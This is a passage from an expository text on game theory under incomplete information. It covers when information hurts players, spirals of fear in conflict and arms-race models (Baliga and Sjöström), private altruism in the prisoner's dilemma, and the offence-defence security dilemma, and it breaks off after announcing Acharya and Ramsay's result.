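Cooperation is also harder to sustain. Universal defection remains a pooling equilibrium for every p. If player 2 cooperates in the stag hunt with probability q, player 1 will cooperate only if pq is at least 2/3. At p = 0.8, she has to be about 83 per cent sure that he will cooperate when he knows the game is a stag hunt. If neither player knew the state, 77 per cent would be enough.

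### Temptation and fear

Player 1's reason for defecting changes when player 2 learns the state. If neither player knows it, a player who expects cooperation may be tempted to defect because she might get 4 instead of 3. If player 2 knows it, player 1 can never get the 4, because player 2 always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the state that offers it. He cooperates only in the stag hunt, where she does better by cooperating too. She may still defect for fear of getting −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting would give her 1. Cooperating gains her 1 in the stag hunt and loses her 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it is worthwhile only if the stag hunt is at least twice as likely as the prisoner's dilemma.

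Informing one player removes one obstacle to cooperation and creates another. The new obstacle is bigger with the payoffs of the two-state game, but the old one can be bigger if the temptation to defect is larger. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma yields 6 instead of 4, and that p is 0.7. If neither player knows the state, defecting against a cooperator yields 3.2 on average, so both players defect and get 1 each. If player 2 knows the state, player 1 expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.7 from defecting. There is then an equilibrium with cooperation in the stag hunt, in which player 1 gets 1.8 and player 2 gets 3.9, so informing only player 2 makes both players better off.

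So informing player 2 can hurt both players, help both, or help only player 2, depending on the payoffs and the prior. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of all three results, and of a fourth in which information helps only the player who does not receive it.

Player 2 earns 3 without knowing the state and 1 when he knows it, but he can't solve this by deciding to ignore what he has learned, because player 1 would have to count on his ignoring it. If she did, she would cooperate at p = 0.6, and he would then get 4 by defecting whenever he saw the prisoner's dilemma. Even if he sincerely intended to cooperate in both states, he would have a reason to change his mind once he saw that one. Game Theory 101, a teaching website, explains that a player's ignorance can make some cooperative strategies credible, and that private information can take that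 credibility away. This depends on player 1 knowing that he is informed. Information he held secretly would not change her behaviour, a case that a later section covers.

In the two-state game, it is unclear how much harm the information does, because mutual defection was already an equilibrium when neither player knew the state, and pessimistic players might have defected anyway. An example from Osborne avoids this problem because it has exactly one equilibrium under each information structure. The example has two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses between a safe action and a trusting one. Player 2 chooses either a compromise that works equally well in both states or one of two specialised actions, each of which suits one state and fails in the other. The payoffs below list player 1's first and use one possible value for a number that Osborne leaves open.

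| Player 1's action | Compromise | Specialised action that suits the state | Specialised action that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Trusting | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 does not know the state, a specialised action is right only half the time. If player 1 trusts him, it gives him 1.5 on average, while the compromise gives him 2. The compromise is also better for him if she plays safe, so he chooses it, she trusts him, and each gets 2. If he knows the state, the right specialised action gives him more than the compromise whatever she does. She foresees this and plays safe, so she gets 1 and he gets 0.3.

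In this example, player 2's information lowers his own payoff by 1.7 and player 1's by 1. The harm comes entirely from player 2's new ability to take advantage of her trust, not from an unlucky choice between equilibria. The two states differ only in which specialised action works, so the players' interests are no more aligned in one than in the other.

### When it matters who finds out

So far, player 2 has been the one who learns the state. It doesn't matter which player learns it in the two-state game, because the players are in the same position, but it does matter in other games.

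Suppose each player chooses heads or tails. With probability 0.8 they are in an aligned state, in which each gains 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. With probability 0.2 they play matching pennies for 1, with player 1 trying to match. The table gives expected payoffs in the equilibria in which the players always match in the aligned state, for instance because both expect heads. In other equilibria, they sometimes fail to match in that state.

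| Who knows the state | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only player 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only player 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If neither player knows the state, both choose heads. Player 1 gets 1 in either state. Player 2 gets 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 1 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.6. Choosing tails would give him 1 in matching pennies and 0 in the aligned state, an average of only 0.2.

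If only player 1 learns the state, nothing changes. Player 2 still chooses heads in both states because he cannot tell them apart, and player 1's best reply to heads is heads in both. She gains nothing from the information, because learning the state can help a player only if it would sometimes lead her to act differently.

If only player 2 learns the state, he chooses heads in the aligned state and tails in matching pennies, and gets 1 every time. Player 1 knows he will do this but does not know the state, so her best choice is heads. She then matches him with probability 0.8 and loses 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.6. If she chose tails, she would match him only in matching pennies and would expect 0.2.

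If both players know the state, they match in the aligned state and get 1 each. In matching pennies, both choose at random and each has an expected payoff of 0. Before learning the state, each therefore expects 0.8.

Information that was useless to player 1 is now worth 0.2 to her because player 2 no longer does the same thing in both states. Her payoffs have not changed, and she still wants to match him in both states. When he is uninformed, heads is her best reply in each state. When he chooses heads in one state and tails in the other, she has to know the state to match him. Once she knows it, he can no longer rely on her choosing heads in matching pennies, so he has to randomise as well. Whether information is useful to a player therefore depends on her best reply to the other player's plan in each state, not only on what she wants.

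The payoffs in every row add up to 1.6. The players' payoffs total 2 in the aligned state and 0 in matching pennies, so as long as they match in the aligned state, information can only move payoffs from one player to the other. In the two-state game, information could also lower the total, because mutual defection leaves both players worse off.

The coordination is also less secure than the table may suggest. If r is the probability of the aligned state, then when neither player knows the state, both choosing heads is an equilibrium only if r is at least 2/3. Below that, player 2 would rather choose tails. The equilibrium in which only player 2 knows the state also requires r to be at least 2/3, because below that player 1 would rather choose tails, giving up on the aligned state to win at matching pennies.

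### When the better-informed player earns less

In the two-state game the informed player never did worse than the uninformed one, although both could do badly. In other games the better-informed player can do worse, even when the players are otherwise in the same position. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which the player who knows the state exactly earns less than the one with only a crude signal.

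Each player decides whether to invest. A player who does not invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, where θ measures how good conditions are. The value of θ is equally likely to be −1, a middle value between 1/2 and 1 (here 0.75), or 2. Player 1 knows θ. Player 2 sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when θ is 0.75.

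Awaya and Krishna solve the game by ruling out actions that cannot be best. Player 1 never invests when θ is −1 and always invests when it is 2, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 gets a bad signal, θ is −1 with probability 2/3, and his expected payoff from investing is negative even if player 1 invests in the middle state. If he gets a good signal, θ is 2 with probability 2/3, and his expected payoff from investing is at least 1.25. So player 2 invests only after a good signal. In the middle state, player 1 then knows that he will invest with probability one half. Her expected payoff from investing is half of 0.75 plus half of −0.25, or 0.25, which is more than the 0 she gets from not investing, so she invests and the game has a single equilibrium.

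| θ | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Does not invest | Does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Invests | Invests half the time | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Invests | Invests | 2 | 2 |

The players' payoffs differ only in the middle state, which is a stag hunt. Player 1 sometimes invests alone there and loses 0.25. Player 2 never invests alone, because Player 1 always invests when Player 2's signal is good. Averaged over the three states, Player 1 gets 0.75 and Player 2 gets about 0.79.

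Awaya and Krishna explain this by distinguishing *fundamental uncertainty*, which is about the facts that determine the payoffs, from *strategic uncertainty*, which is about what the other player will do. Player 1 has no fundamental uncertainty, but in the middle state, where player 2's choice matters most to her, her strategic uncertainty is as high as possible. After a good signal, player 2 doesn't know whether θ is 0.75 or 2, but this hardly matters to him because he should invest in either case and is certain that she will invest.

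In this game, she would be better off seeing his signal than knowing θ exactly. Both players would then invest only after a good signal, and each would get about 0.79. Knowing θ as well would not increase her payoff.

Player 2 comes out ahead because his signal is informative enough to guide his choice, and player 1 cannot see it, so she cannot be sure what he will do. Ignorance alone would not give him this advantage. If he received no signal, she would earn more than he does in every equilibrium, including one in which he always invests and the payoffs are about 0.92 for her and 0.25 for him. His advantage also does not depend on a conflict state, because neither player gains by making the other worse off in any of the three states.

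The result also holds when θ can take any value. Awaya and Krishna let θ follow a normal distribution and make a good signal more likely as θ rises. The chance of a good signal passes one half when θ reaches some value v between 1/2 and 1. Player 2 again follows his signal. If he invests with probability G(θ), player 1's expected payoff from investing is

G(θ) × θ + (1 − G(θ)) × (θ − 1) = θ − (1 − G(θ))

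She therefore invests whenever θ is at least the probability that he will not. At θ = v, his signal is equally likely to be good or bad, so that probability is one half. This is less than v, so she already invests at that point. Her cut-off is somewhat below v, so she invests alone more often than he does. Awaya and Krishna prove that if the distribution of θ is wide enough and his signal switches sharply enough from bad to good, there is a unique equilibrium in which player 2 earns more. In the case they plot, with v = 0.75, this happens when the standard deviation measuring the noise in his signal is below 0.2.

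The condition that v is above 1/2 is essential because investing is then risk-dominant, so player 1 invests even when player 2 has only a 50% chance of investing. If the middle value in the three-state example were 0.4, player 1 would lose 0.1 on average by investing, so she would not invest. Player 2 would still invest after a good signal and would lose 0.6 each time he did so in the middle state. The better-informed player would then earn more. Exact knowledge of θ is therefore a disadvantage only when it leads a player to invest even though the other may not.

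Awaya and Krishna show that the informed player earns less than her opponent, not that she earns less than she would have without the information. In the two-state game at p = 0.6, by contrast, both players earn 1, but the informed player would have earned 3 without the information.

The better-informed player can also be at a disadvantage when the two are outright competitors. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) study a race between an established firm and a startup to develop an innovation that may be impossible. The firms differ only in their information about whether it can be done, and the established firm's is better. There is an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and expects higher profits, and when the information gap is large, every equilibrium has this outcome.

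## When each player's motives are private

In the games described so far, a single fact determines both players' payoffs. But each player's motives may instead be private. For example, two governments may each know exactly what a weapon is worth to them but not whether the other wants one for defence or conquest.

In the private-motives version of the two-state game, each player privately draws a payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 with probability p and 4 otherwise. A player who draws 4 always defects, and one who draws 2 cooperates only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Cooperation therefore requires p to be at least 2/3, the same threshold as when only one player knew the shared state. At p = 0.6, everyone defects. At p = 0.8, players who drew 2 cooperate in one equilibrium, and everyone defects in another.

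Now suppose the number can take any value between 2 and 3.25, all equally likely. As before, 20 per cent of players have a number above 3 and so prefer to defect against a cooperator, and none of them is as strongly tempted as a player who draws 4. Yet nobody can now be expected to cooperate. Because the 20 per cent defect, the probability of meeting a cooperator is at most 0.8, which is enough only for the 40 per cent of players whose number is 2.5 or less. The probability therefore falls to at most 0.4, but even the least tempted player needs two thirds. With only two possible numbers, the remaining players were not close to defecting, so the 20 per cent could not start this chain.

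### The conflict game

In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) study such chains in a game in which two players each choose to act as a hawk or a dove. Playing hawk might mean buying weapons or sending soldiers into disputed territory. Each player has a private level of hostility, h, which is the player's payoff from playing hawk against a dove. Peace has a payoff of 0, and h can be negative.

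| Own action | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | h − c | h |
| Dove | −d | 0 |

A player who faces a hawk loses c if they play hawk and d if they play dove. Both c and d are the same for the two players and are common knowledge. Playing hawk is better against a hawk if h is above c − d, and better against a dove if h is above 0. These two comparisons give four kinds of type.

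| Type | Hostility | Best reply to a hawk | Best reply to a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant hawk | Above both 0 and c − d | Hawk | Hawk |
| Dominant dove | Below both 0 and c − d | Dove | Dove |
| Coordination type | Between c − d and 0 | Hawk | Dove |
| Opportunist | Between 0 and c − d | Dove | Hawk |

Coordination types exist only if d is larger than c, which means that being caught unprepared is worse than fighting. Two coordination types who knew each other's hostility would be in a stag hunt. Opportunists exist only if c is larger than d, and two of them would be playing chicken. Two dominant hawks who prefer peace to mutual aggression are in a prisoner's dilemma. A player therefore knows her own preferences but not which of these games she is in, because that also depends on the other player's preferences.

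Suppose first that d is larger than c and that the players' hostilities are independent draws from the same distribution. If the other player plays hawk with probability w, a player with hostility h expects h − cw from playing hawk and −dw from playing dove. The difference is

h + (d − c)w

This rises with h, so every best reply has a *cutoff*, with types above it playing hawk and types below it playing dove. It also rises with w, so aggression is a strategic complement, meaning each player is more inclined to play hawk when the other is more likely to.

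Let F(x) be the probability that a player's hostility is at most x. If both players use the cutoff h\*, each plays hawk with probability 1 − F(h\*). A player exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

h\* + (d − c)(1 − F(h\*)) = 0

For example, let d − c be 1 and let h be equally likely to take any value from −1.2 to 0.4. A quarter of the types are dominant hawks, with h above 0. An eighth are dominant doves, with h below −1, and the remaining five eighths are coordination types. F(h) is (h + 1.2)/1.6, and the equation gives h\* = −2/3. Two thirds of all types therefore play hawk, although only a quarter would play hawk against a player they knew would play dove.

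Private motives make peace much less common. If players could see each other's hostility, two players who were not dominant hawks could always keep the peace, and such pairs would make up 9/16 of encounters. When motives are private, both players play dove in only 1/9 of encounters.

### The spiral of fear

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in 1960 with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

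In the numerical example, everyone knows that the dominant hawks play hawk, so the chance of meeting a hawk is at least 25 per cent. With d − c equal to 1, that is enough to make anyone with hostility above −0.25 play hawk too. These additional hawks would have been peaceful if they had been sure that the other player would be, but they raise the minimum chance of meeting a hawk to 41 per cent. Players with hostility above −0.41 then play hawk too, and so on.

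A second spiral starts with the dominant doves. Because they never play hawk, the chance of meeting a hawk is at most 87.5 per cent, so players with hostility below −0.875 can safely play dove. This lowers that maximum to 80 per cent, which reassures players who are somewhat more hostile.

| Step | Least possible share of hawks | Greatest possible share of hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant types only | 25% | 87.5% |
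| After one round | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| After two rounds | 50.4% | 74.8% |
| After three rounds | 56.5% | 71.8% |
| In the limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The two spirals meet at the equilibrium cutoff. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the players therefore need not start with correct expectations about each other. It is enough that both are rational, both know this, and so on through the rounds. In the stag hunts of the earlier sections, the payoffs left open whether the players would trust each other, but here only one outcome remains.

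The evenly spread types of the example also give a simple rule. If the other player plays hawk with probability w, a fraction w of the coordination types join the dominant hawks. With A for the share of dominant hawks and B for the share of dominant doves, w must equal A + (1 − A − B)w, and therefore

w = A / (A + B)

The coordination types divide between war and peace in the same proportion as the types who cannot be influenced, the dominant hawks and dominant doves. In the example, that proportion is two to one. Because the split depends on this ratio, even a very small number of dominant hawks can do great damage if there are still fewer dominant doves.

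Fear also magnifies the effect of small changes in the payoffs. If d − c falls from 1 to 0.8 in the example, the share who play hawk drops from two thirds to one half. If it rises to 1.2, no dominant doves are left and everybody plays hawk. The share of dominant hawks is 25 per cent in all three cases.

When player 2 has a reputation for hostility, player 1 will attack at a lower level of hostility than player 2 will, because she has more reason to be afraid. Suppose everyone knows that player 2's hostility comes from a range 0.1 higher than player 1's, from −1.1 to 0.5. Player 1 now plays hawk if her hostility is above −0.77, while player 2 does so only above −0.73, so only player 1 would attack at −0.75. Player 2 still plays hawk slightly more often overall, 77 per cent of the time compared with 73 per cent for player 1, and both do so more often than when neither had the reputation.

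Baliga's (2023) lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict* reproduce a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent money for nothing, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It left out the case in which neither country built, which an official would not need to consider if he were certain that Russia would build.

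It is hard to prove from history that fear caused a particular conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, concede that people will inevitably disagree about the origins of wars. For example, Russia's wish to control the Turkish Straits could have come from insecurity or from greed. The model shows that fear is enough to cause conflict between mostly peaceful players, so an outside observer who sees both players act aggressively cannot tell whether either of them wanted a fight.

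### Why types must be widely spread

The equilibrium is unique if the density of types, F′(h), is below 1/(d − c) everywhere. When types are evenly spread, this condition holds if the range of hostility is wider than d − c. In the example, the range is 1.6 and d − c is 1, so the condition holds.

To see why, suppose both players lower their cutoffs from an equilibrium by a small amount e. This adds about F′(h\*) × e to the probability of meeting a hawk, so the expected advantage of playing hawk rises by about (d − c) × F′(h\*) × e. But the player at the new cutoff is less hostile by e. If the density is below 1/(d − c), the extra fear is too small to make up for the lower hostility, and this player prefers to play dove. Since the same is true at every cutoff, there cannot be a second equilibrium cutoff.

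Now suppose that 98 per cent of types have hostility very close to −0.5, while 1 per cent are dominant hawks and 1 per cent are dominant doves. With d − c still equal to 1, a player in the large group plays hawk only if the chance of meeting a hawk is about one half or more. That chance is 1 per cent if the others in the group play dove and 99 per cent if they play hawk, so both outcomes are equilibria. The spirals cannot start because no coordination types are close enough to the dominant types for the small chance of meeting one to change their choice.

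A range longer than d − c cannot consist of coordination types alone, so the condition also guarantees that some types have a dominant action. If those types are all dominant hawks, everyone plays hawk, and likewise for doves. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a single equilibrium.

More uncertainty about motives makes behaviour easier to predict. A player may know almost exactly how hostile the other is and still have to guess whether the other will be trusting. But when types vary widely, a player can work out that certain types must fight and others must not, then reason from those types to the rest.

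### How a few hostile types can make an arms race certain

The most extreme result comes from an earlier model in Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), where two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each government privately knows its cost of building, k, which lies between 0 and some maximum. If only one builds, it gains g and the other loses d. If neither builds, both get 0.

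A government whose cost is below g builds whatever the other does. If g is small, such governments are rare. All others would rather that neither built, but would build if they were sure that the other would. The highest possible cost is below d, so there are no dominant doves. Baliga and Sjöström prove that for any g above zero, however small, every type builds in the only equilibrium as long as

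F(k) × d ≥ k for every possible cost k

Under the *multiplier condition*, F(k) × d is at least k for every cost of arming k. Here F(k) is the probability that the other government's cost is k or less, and d is the loss a government suffers if it stays unarmed while the other arms. If all governments with costs below k arm, one with cost k expects to lose at least F(k) × d by staying unarmed. That is at least what the weapons would cost, so it arms too. The spiral continues until even the most peaceful type arms.

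Suppose d is 1, g is 0.009, and every cost from 0 to 0.9 is equally likely. Only 1 per cent of governments are then bound to arm. That share rises to 2.1 per cent in the first round of reasoning and 3.3 per cent in the second. It passes one half by the twentieth round and reaches 100 per cent after about 25. If g were exactly 0, there would also be an equilibrium in which nobody armed.

The conclusion rests on several conditions, some of them demanding. One is that there are no dominant doves, meaning governments that refuse to arm under any circumstances. *The Hobbesian Trap* drops this condition, and with evenly spread costs the share of governments that arm is again A/(A + B). If 1 per cent are dominant hawks and 4 per cent are dominant doves, 20 per cent arm, whereas all would arm if there were no doves. The possibility of facing a dove reassures other governments, so fewer of them arm.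 Whether dominant doves are rarer than dominant hawks is an empirical question, and the 2004 result assumes that there are none.

The multiplier condition also depends on the distribution of costs. It holds if all costs are equally likely or if low costs are more common than high ones. It fails if low costs are rare enough, or if nearly all governments have about the same cost. As an example of rare low costs, if F(k) is (k/0.9)² and g is 0.09, 1 per cent of governments are again dominant hawks. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, but in another equilibrium only 1.3 per cent arm, because so few governments have costs close to those of the dominant hawks that the spiral stops almost at once.

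The spiral also requires the two governments' costs to be independent and both private, so that the distrust is mutual. If everyone knew one government's cost, and g were small, there would be an equilibrium in which the two governments almost always stayed unarmed. In an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, discussed in a later section, states are either greedy or seek only security. A few greedy states do not set off a spiral in that model because there are no types in between.

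The result also depends on strong assumptions about the players. A government that followed the reasoning for only ten steps would put the danger at about 16 per cent, and would not arm if its cost were 0.5. To be persuaded to arm, it would have to expect its neighbour to carry the reasoning much further, or have learned from experience how neighbours behave. Neither is very likely in a single decision about a new weapon. The model is more persuasive as an account of why distrust between peaceful governments tends to grow than as a prediction that every government will arm when 1 per cent of types are hostile.

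The governments in this model cannot communicate. Baliga and Sjöström show that even non-binding talk can make an arms race unlikely, as a later section explains.

### When fear makes players back down

If c is larger than d, a clash between two hawks is worse than giving way. Aggression is then a strategic substitute, meaning that playing hawk becomes less attractive as the other player becomes more likely to do so. Opportunists replace the coordination types.

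Fear now has the opposite effect. An opportunist with hostility just above 0 would gain very little by playing hawk against a dove, so even a small chance of meeting a dominant hawk makes her back down. Opportunists near the top of the range would play dove only if they were almost certain of meeting a hawk, so they play hawk once they know that the least hostile opportunists will back down. This makes the next least hostile opportunists back down too. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by fear".

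Suppose c − d is 1 and hostility is equally likely to take any value from −0.4 to 1.2. The cutoff equation gives h\* = 0.46, and 46 per cent of types play hawk. The table compares this result with the earlier example, in which d − c was 1.

| | Stag hunt example | Chicken example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant hawks | 25% | 12.5% |
| Dominant doves | 12.5% | 25% |
| Would play hawk against a certain dove | 25% | 75% |
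| Play hawk in equilibrium | 67% | 46% |
| Player 1 and player 2 play hawk if player 2's range is 0.1 higher | 73% and 77% | 40% and 56% |

Uncertainty about the other player's motives raises the share of hawks from 25 to 67 per cent in the stag hunt example and lowers it from 75 to 46 per cent in the chicken example. A reputation for hostility makes both players more aggressive in the stag hunt, but in chicken it emboldens the player who has it and intimidates the other.

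With independent types, the uniqueness condition is the same as before, except that the density must be below 1/(c − d). But when the players are alike and one kind of dominant type is missing, the result is no longer peace or war for everyone. If there are no dominant doves, for instance, the opportunists still cannot all play hawk, because each would then prefer to back down.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a model to determine which of the two games a conflict resembles. In the model, two countries share a disputed territory, and each may demand more of it. If only one makes a demand, the other can concede or fight, and if both do, they fight. Aggression is a strategic complement if the losses from war are small and moving first gives a large enough military advantage, and a strategic substitute otherwise. A country fears losing land to the first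 mover and hopes to gain land by moving first. Since each additional piece of land is worth less than the last, the fear is stronger, so a large advantage can make the game resemble a stag hunt.

In this model, a more destructive war can make aggression more likely. The victim of a demand will concede more to avoid war, so the aggressor gains more by making demands, at least until the victim would concede everything. The classification depends on the victim being able to concede. Baliga and Sjöström note that if an attack led to war automatically, actions could be strategic complements even when war is very destructive. A threat to seize a border province and a surprise missile strike may therefore call for different models, even between the same two countries.

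### When one's own hostility is a clue to the other's

It is reasonable to assume that the players' motives are independent if hostility comes from a leader's temperament or domestic politics, but less so if two countries want the same oil field. A government that thinks the field is valuable will suspect that its rival thinks so too, so it can infer something about its rival's eagerness to fight from its own.

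This kind of correlation has two opposing effects in the stag hunt case. It strengthens the spiral of fear, because a coordination type who is almost a dominant hawk now thinks the other player is quite likely to be a dominant hawk. But it also makes each player less uncertain about how hostile the other is, and when players are fairly sure of each other's payoffs, trust and distrust can again both be equilibria.

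The uniqueness conditions show how these effects combine. Let F(s | t) be the probability that the other player's hostility is at most s when one's own is t. Write F₁ for the rate at which this probability changes with s and F₂ for the rate at which it changes with t. When aggression is a strategic complement, the equilibrium is unique if

F₁(s | t) + F₂(s | t) < 1/(d − c)

for all s and t. Correlation can make F₁ larger by concentrating a player's beliefs around her own type. It also makes F₂ negative, because a more hostile player thinks the other is less likely to be peaceful. The two partly cancel. If the correlation comes from a common value plus very small private differences, their sum approaches zero and the equilibrium is unique. This is the case of *global games*, which the next section covers.

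In chicken, the corresponding condition is F₁ − F₂ < 1/(c − d), where the minus sign makes the two effects add up. A second condition of the same form rules out equilibria without cutoffs. The spiral of deterrence depends on weak opportunists fearing that they may be facing a dominant hawk. If types are strongly correlated, a weak opportunist thinks she is probably facing another weak opportunist and has no particular reason to back down. Correlation therefore always makes a unique equilibrium harder to guarantee in chicken.

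Baliga and Sjöström analyze a case where each player's hostility is a common value plus a private part that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Chicken has a unique equilibrium if ε is more than twice c − d. If ε is less than one eighth of c − d and the players are about equally hostile, it has several, and in some of them a player fights at lower levels of hostility but backs down at higher ones. Even when ε is small, if player 2 is known to be more hostile by more than 2ε and each player has dominant types of both kinds, all of player 2's opportunists fight and all of player 1's back down.

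### Private altruism

Private motives can also be generous. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma played for money and gives each player a private weight α on the other's earnings. A player who earns x while the other earns y has a payoff of x + αy. In one example, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 2.

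A player with α above 1/3 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, but only a player with α above 1 would cooperate with a defector. Those in between are coordination types. If such a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability q, the least altruism at which cooperating is worthwhile is

α\* = (2 − q)/(2 + q)

A player with α = 0.4 therefore has to be at least 86 per cent sure of the other's cooperation.

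In any prisoner's dilemma, the altruism that cooperation requires depends on greed and fear. Greed is the money a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the money she loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. In the example, greed is 1 and fear is 2. When fear is larger, a player who is more confident that the other will cooperate needs less altruism to cooperate herself, so cooperation is a strategic complement. When greed is larger, she needs more altruism, because defecting gains her more against a cooperator than against a defector. The symmetric equilibrium is then unique.

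Hashidate limits the type space to players whose best action depends on how likely they think the other is to cooperate, which in the example means values of α from 1/3 to 1. If all these values are equally likely, there are two symmetric cutoff equilibria, one in which everybody expects cooperation and cooperates, and one in which everybody expects defection and defects. Altruism therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem but does not guarantee cooperation. Hashidate presents this as the first proof that private altruism alone can produce several self-fulfilling outcomes in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and Munoz-Garcia (2010), in *Signaling Concerns about Fairness*, had earlier asked whether uncertainty about a partner's dislike of inequality could select the efficient outcome or sustain more cooperation.

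Both outcomes are possible because the type space contains no unconditional cooperators or defectors, the types that start the spirals in Baliga and Sjöström's models. If α can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, a third of the players always defect, and universal defection becomes the only equilibrium, even though the average player values the other's dollar at half of her own. If α instead ranges from 1/3 to 1.1, about 13 per cent always cooperate, and universal cooperation is the only equilibrium. Average altruism is thus a poor guide to whether people will cooperate, because the minority at either end of the range can matter more.

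Hashidate also drops the common prior, so each player may have a different and possibly mistaken belief about the other's altruism. In equilibrium, player 1's q must equal the probability player 1 assigns to player 2's altruism being above player 2's cutoff, and likewise for player 2. Weakly altruistic players can then cooperate because each overestimates the other's altruism. But to calculate player 2's cutoff, player 1 has to know how likely player 2 thinks cooperation is. So even players who are wrong about each other's altruism must know each other's beliefs, which is a demanding assumption for strangers.

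The last part of the paper considers players who doubt their own beliefs. A player who does not fully trust her estimate shifts it towards less altruistic types, and the shift is larger when her confidence, θ, is lower. In the numerical example, the original estimate is that 64 per cent of possible partners have altruism above a benchmark level. Doubt reduces this to 57 per cent at θ = 20 and to 36 per cent at θ = 5. Hashidate counts a belief as favourable to cooperation if the figure is at least one half, which requires θ to be at least 10.28. He concludes that doubt can destroy cooperation that the original estimate would have supported.

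That example does not support the conclusion well. Its payoffs make greed larger than fear, so by the paper's cutoff rule, a player who becomes more pessimistic about the other's cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate, not more. The figure of 10.28 comes from a shortcut that, as Hashidate acknowledges, leaves out how the other player responds in equilibrium. The argument works better when fear is larger than greed. In the earlier example, the player with α = 0.4 stops cooperating once she thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is below 86 per cent, even if her altruism has not changed and the other player would have cooperated.

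## When both players have imperfect signals of the situation

Two governments may have no doubts about each other's motives and still not know which game they are in, because neither is sure what the available weapons can do. Suppose each has its own intelligence about the weapons and cannot see the other's. As with the untested weapon, one fact determines both players' payoffs, but each player now has a private, slightly unreliable signal of it.

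### Offence and defence

In political science, a *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described it with two payoff tables, a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, each state most wants everyone to disarm, while in the prisoner's dilemma it would rather be the only one armed.

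Whether a state that fears an attack should strike first depends largely on what Jervis calls the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A fearful state then does best to strike first, even if it wants nothing from its neighbour. When defence has the advantage, the same state can dig in and wait without threatening anyone.

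Leaders can misjudge the balance between offence and defence. Bismarck had won his wars quickly and with limited losses, which persuaded most European governments that offence had the advantage. In 1914 both sides therefore believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. The navies, he notes, did stay on the defensive, because everyone knew what submarines, mines and coastal fortifications could do.

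Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show that two armies may still attack after each has learned that defence is stronger, if each learned it privately rather than publicly.

### Acharya and Ramsay's model

The state is a number s that measures the offence-defence balance. If s is 0 or less, offence has the advantage and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If s is above 0, it is a stag hunt. Two countries each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

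| Own action | Stag hunt, other cooperates | Stag hunt, other defects | Prisoner's dilemma, other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | W | 0 | W | 0 |
| Defect | W − b | w | W + a | w |

W is larger than w, and w, a and b are all positive. The payoffs may differ between the countries, but keeping them the same is simpler. Adding 1 to every payoff in the two-state game gives this table with W = 4, w = 2, a = 1 and b = 1.

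In the stag hunt, cooperating instead of defecting gains b if the other country cooperates and loses w if it defects. A country should therefore cooperate only if it gives the other's cooperation a probability of at least

q = w/(w + b)

With the payoffs of the two-state game, q is 2/3, the threshold from earlier sections.

Neither country need observe s exactly. Each receives a private signal x, and a higher signal is better news. Acharya and Ramsay's assumption A1 is that there is some signal level t with two properties:

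- A country whose signal is t or lower is certain that the game is the prisoner's dilemma.
- A country whose signal is t or higher thinks, with probability greater than b/(w + b), that the other country's signal is lower than its own by some definite margin.

Since b/(w + b) equals 1 − q, a country in the same position as in the two-state game must believe there is more than a one-third chance that the other country has worse news.

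Their simplest example meets this condition. Country 1 sees s exactly, and country 2 sees a number equally likely to be anywhere within a small distance ξ of s. Before the signals arrive, all values of s are equally likely. No proper probability distribution has this property, but the beliefs that follow from a signal are still well defined. Each country then thinks that the other's signal is equally likely to be anywhere within ξ of its own, and so has a one-half chance of being lower. One half exceeds b/(w + b) whenever b is smaller than w, which is also the condition for mutual defection to be risk-dominant in the stag hunt.

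### Why everyone defects

Acharya and Ramsay prove that in every game satisfying A1, the only equilibrium has both countries defecting at every signal.

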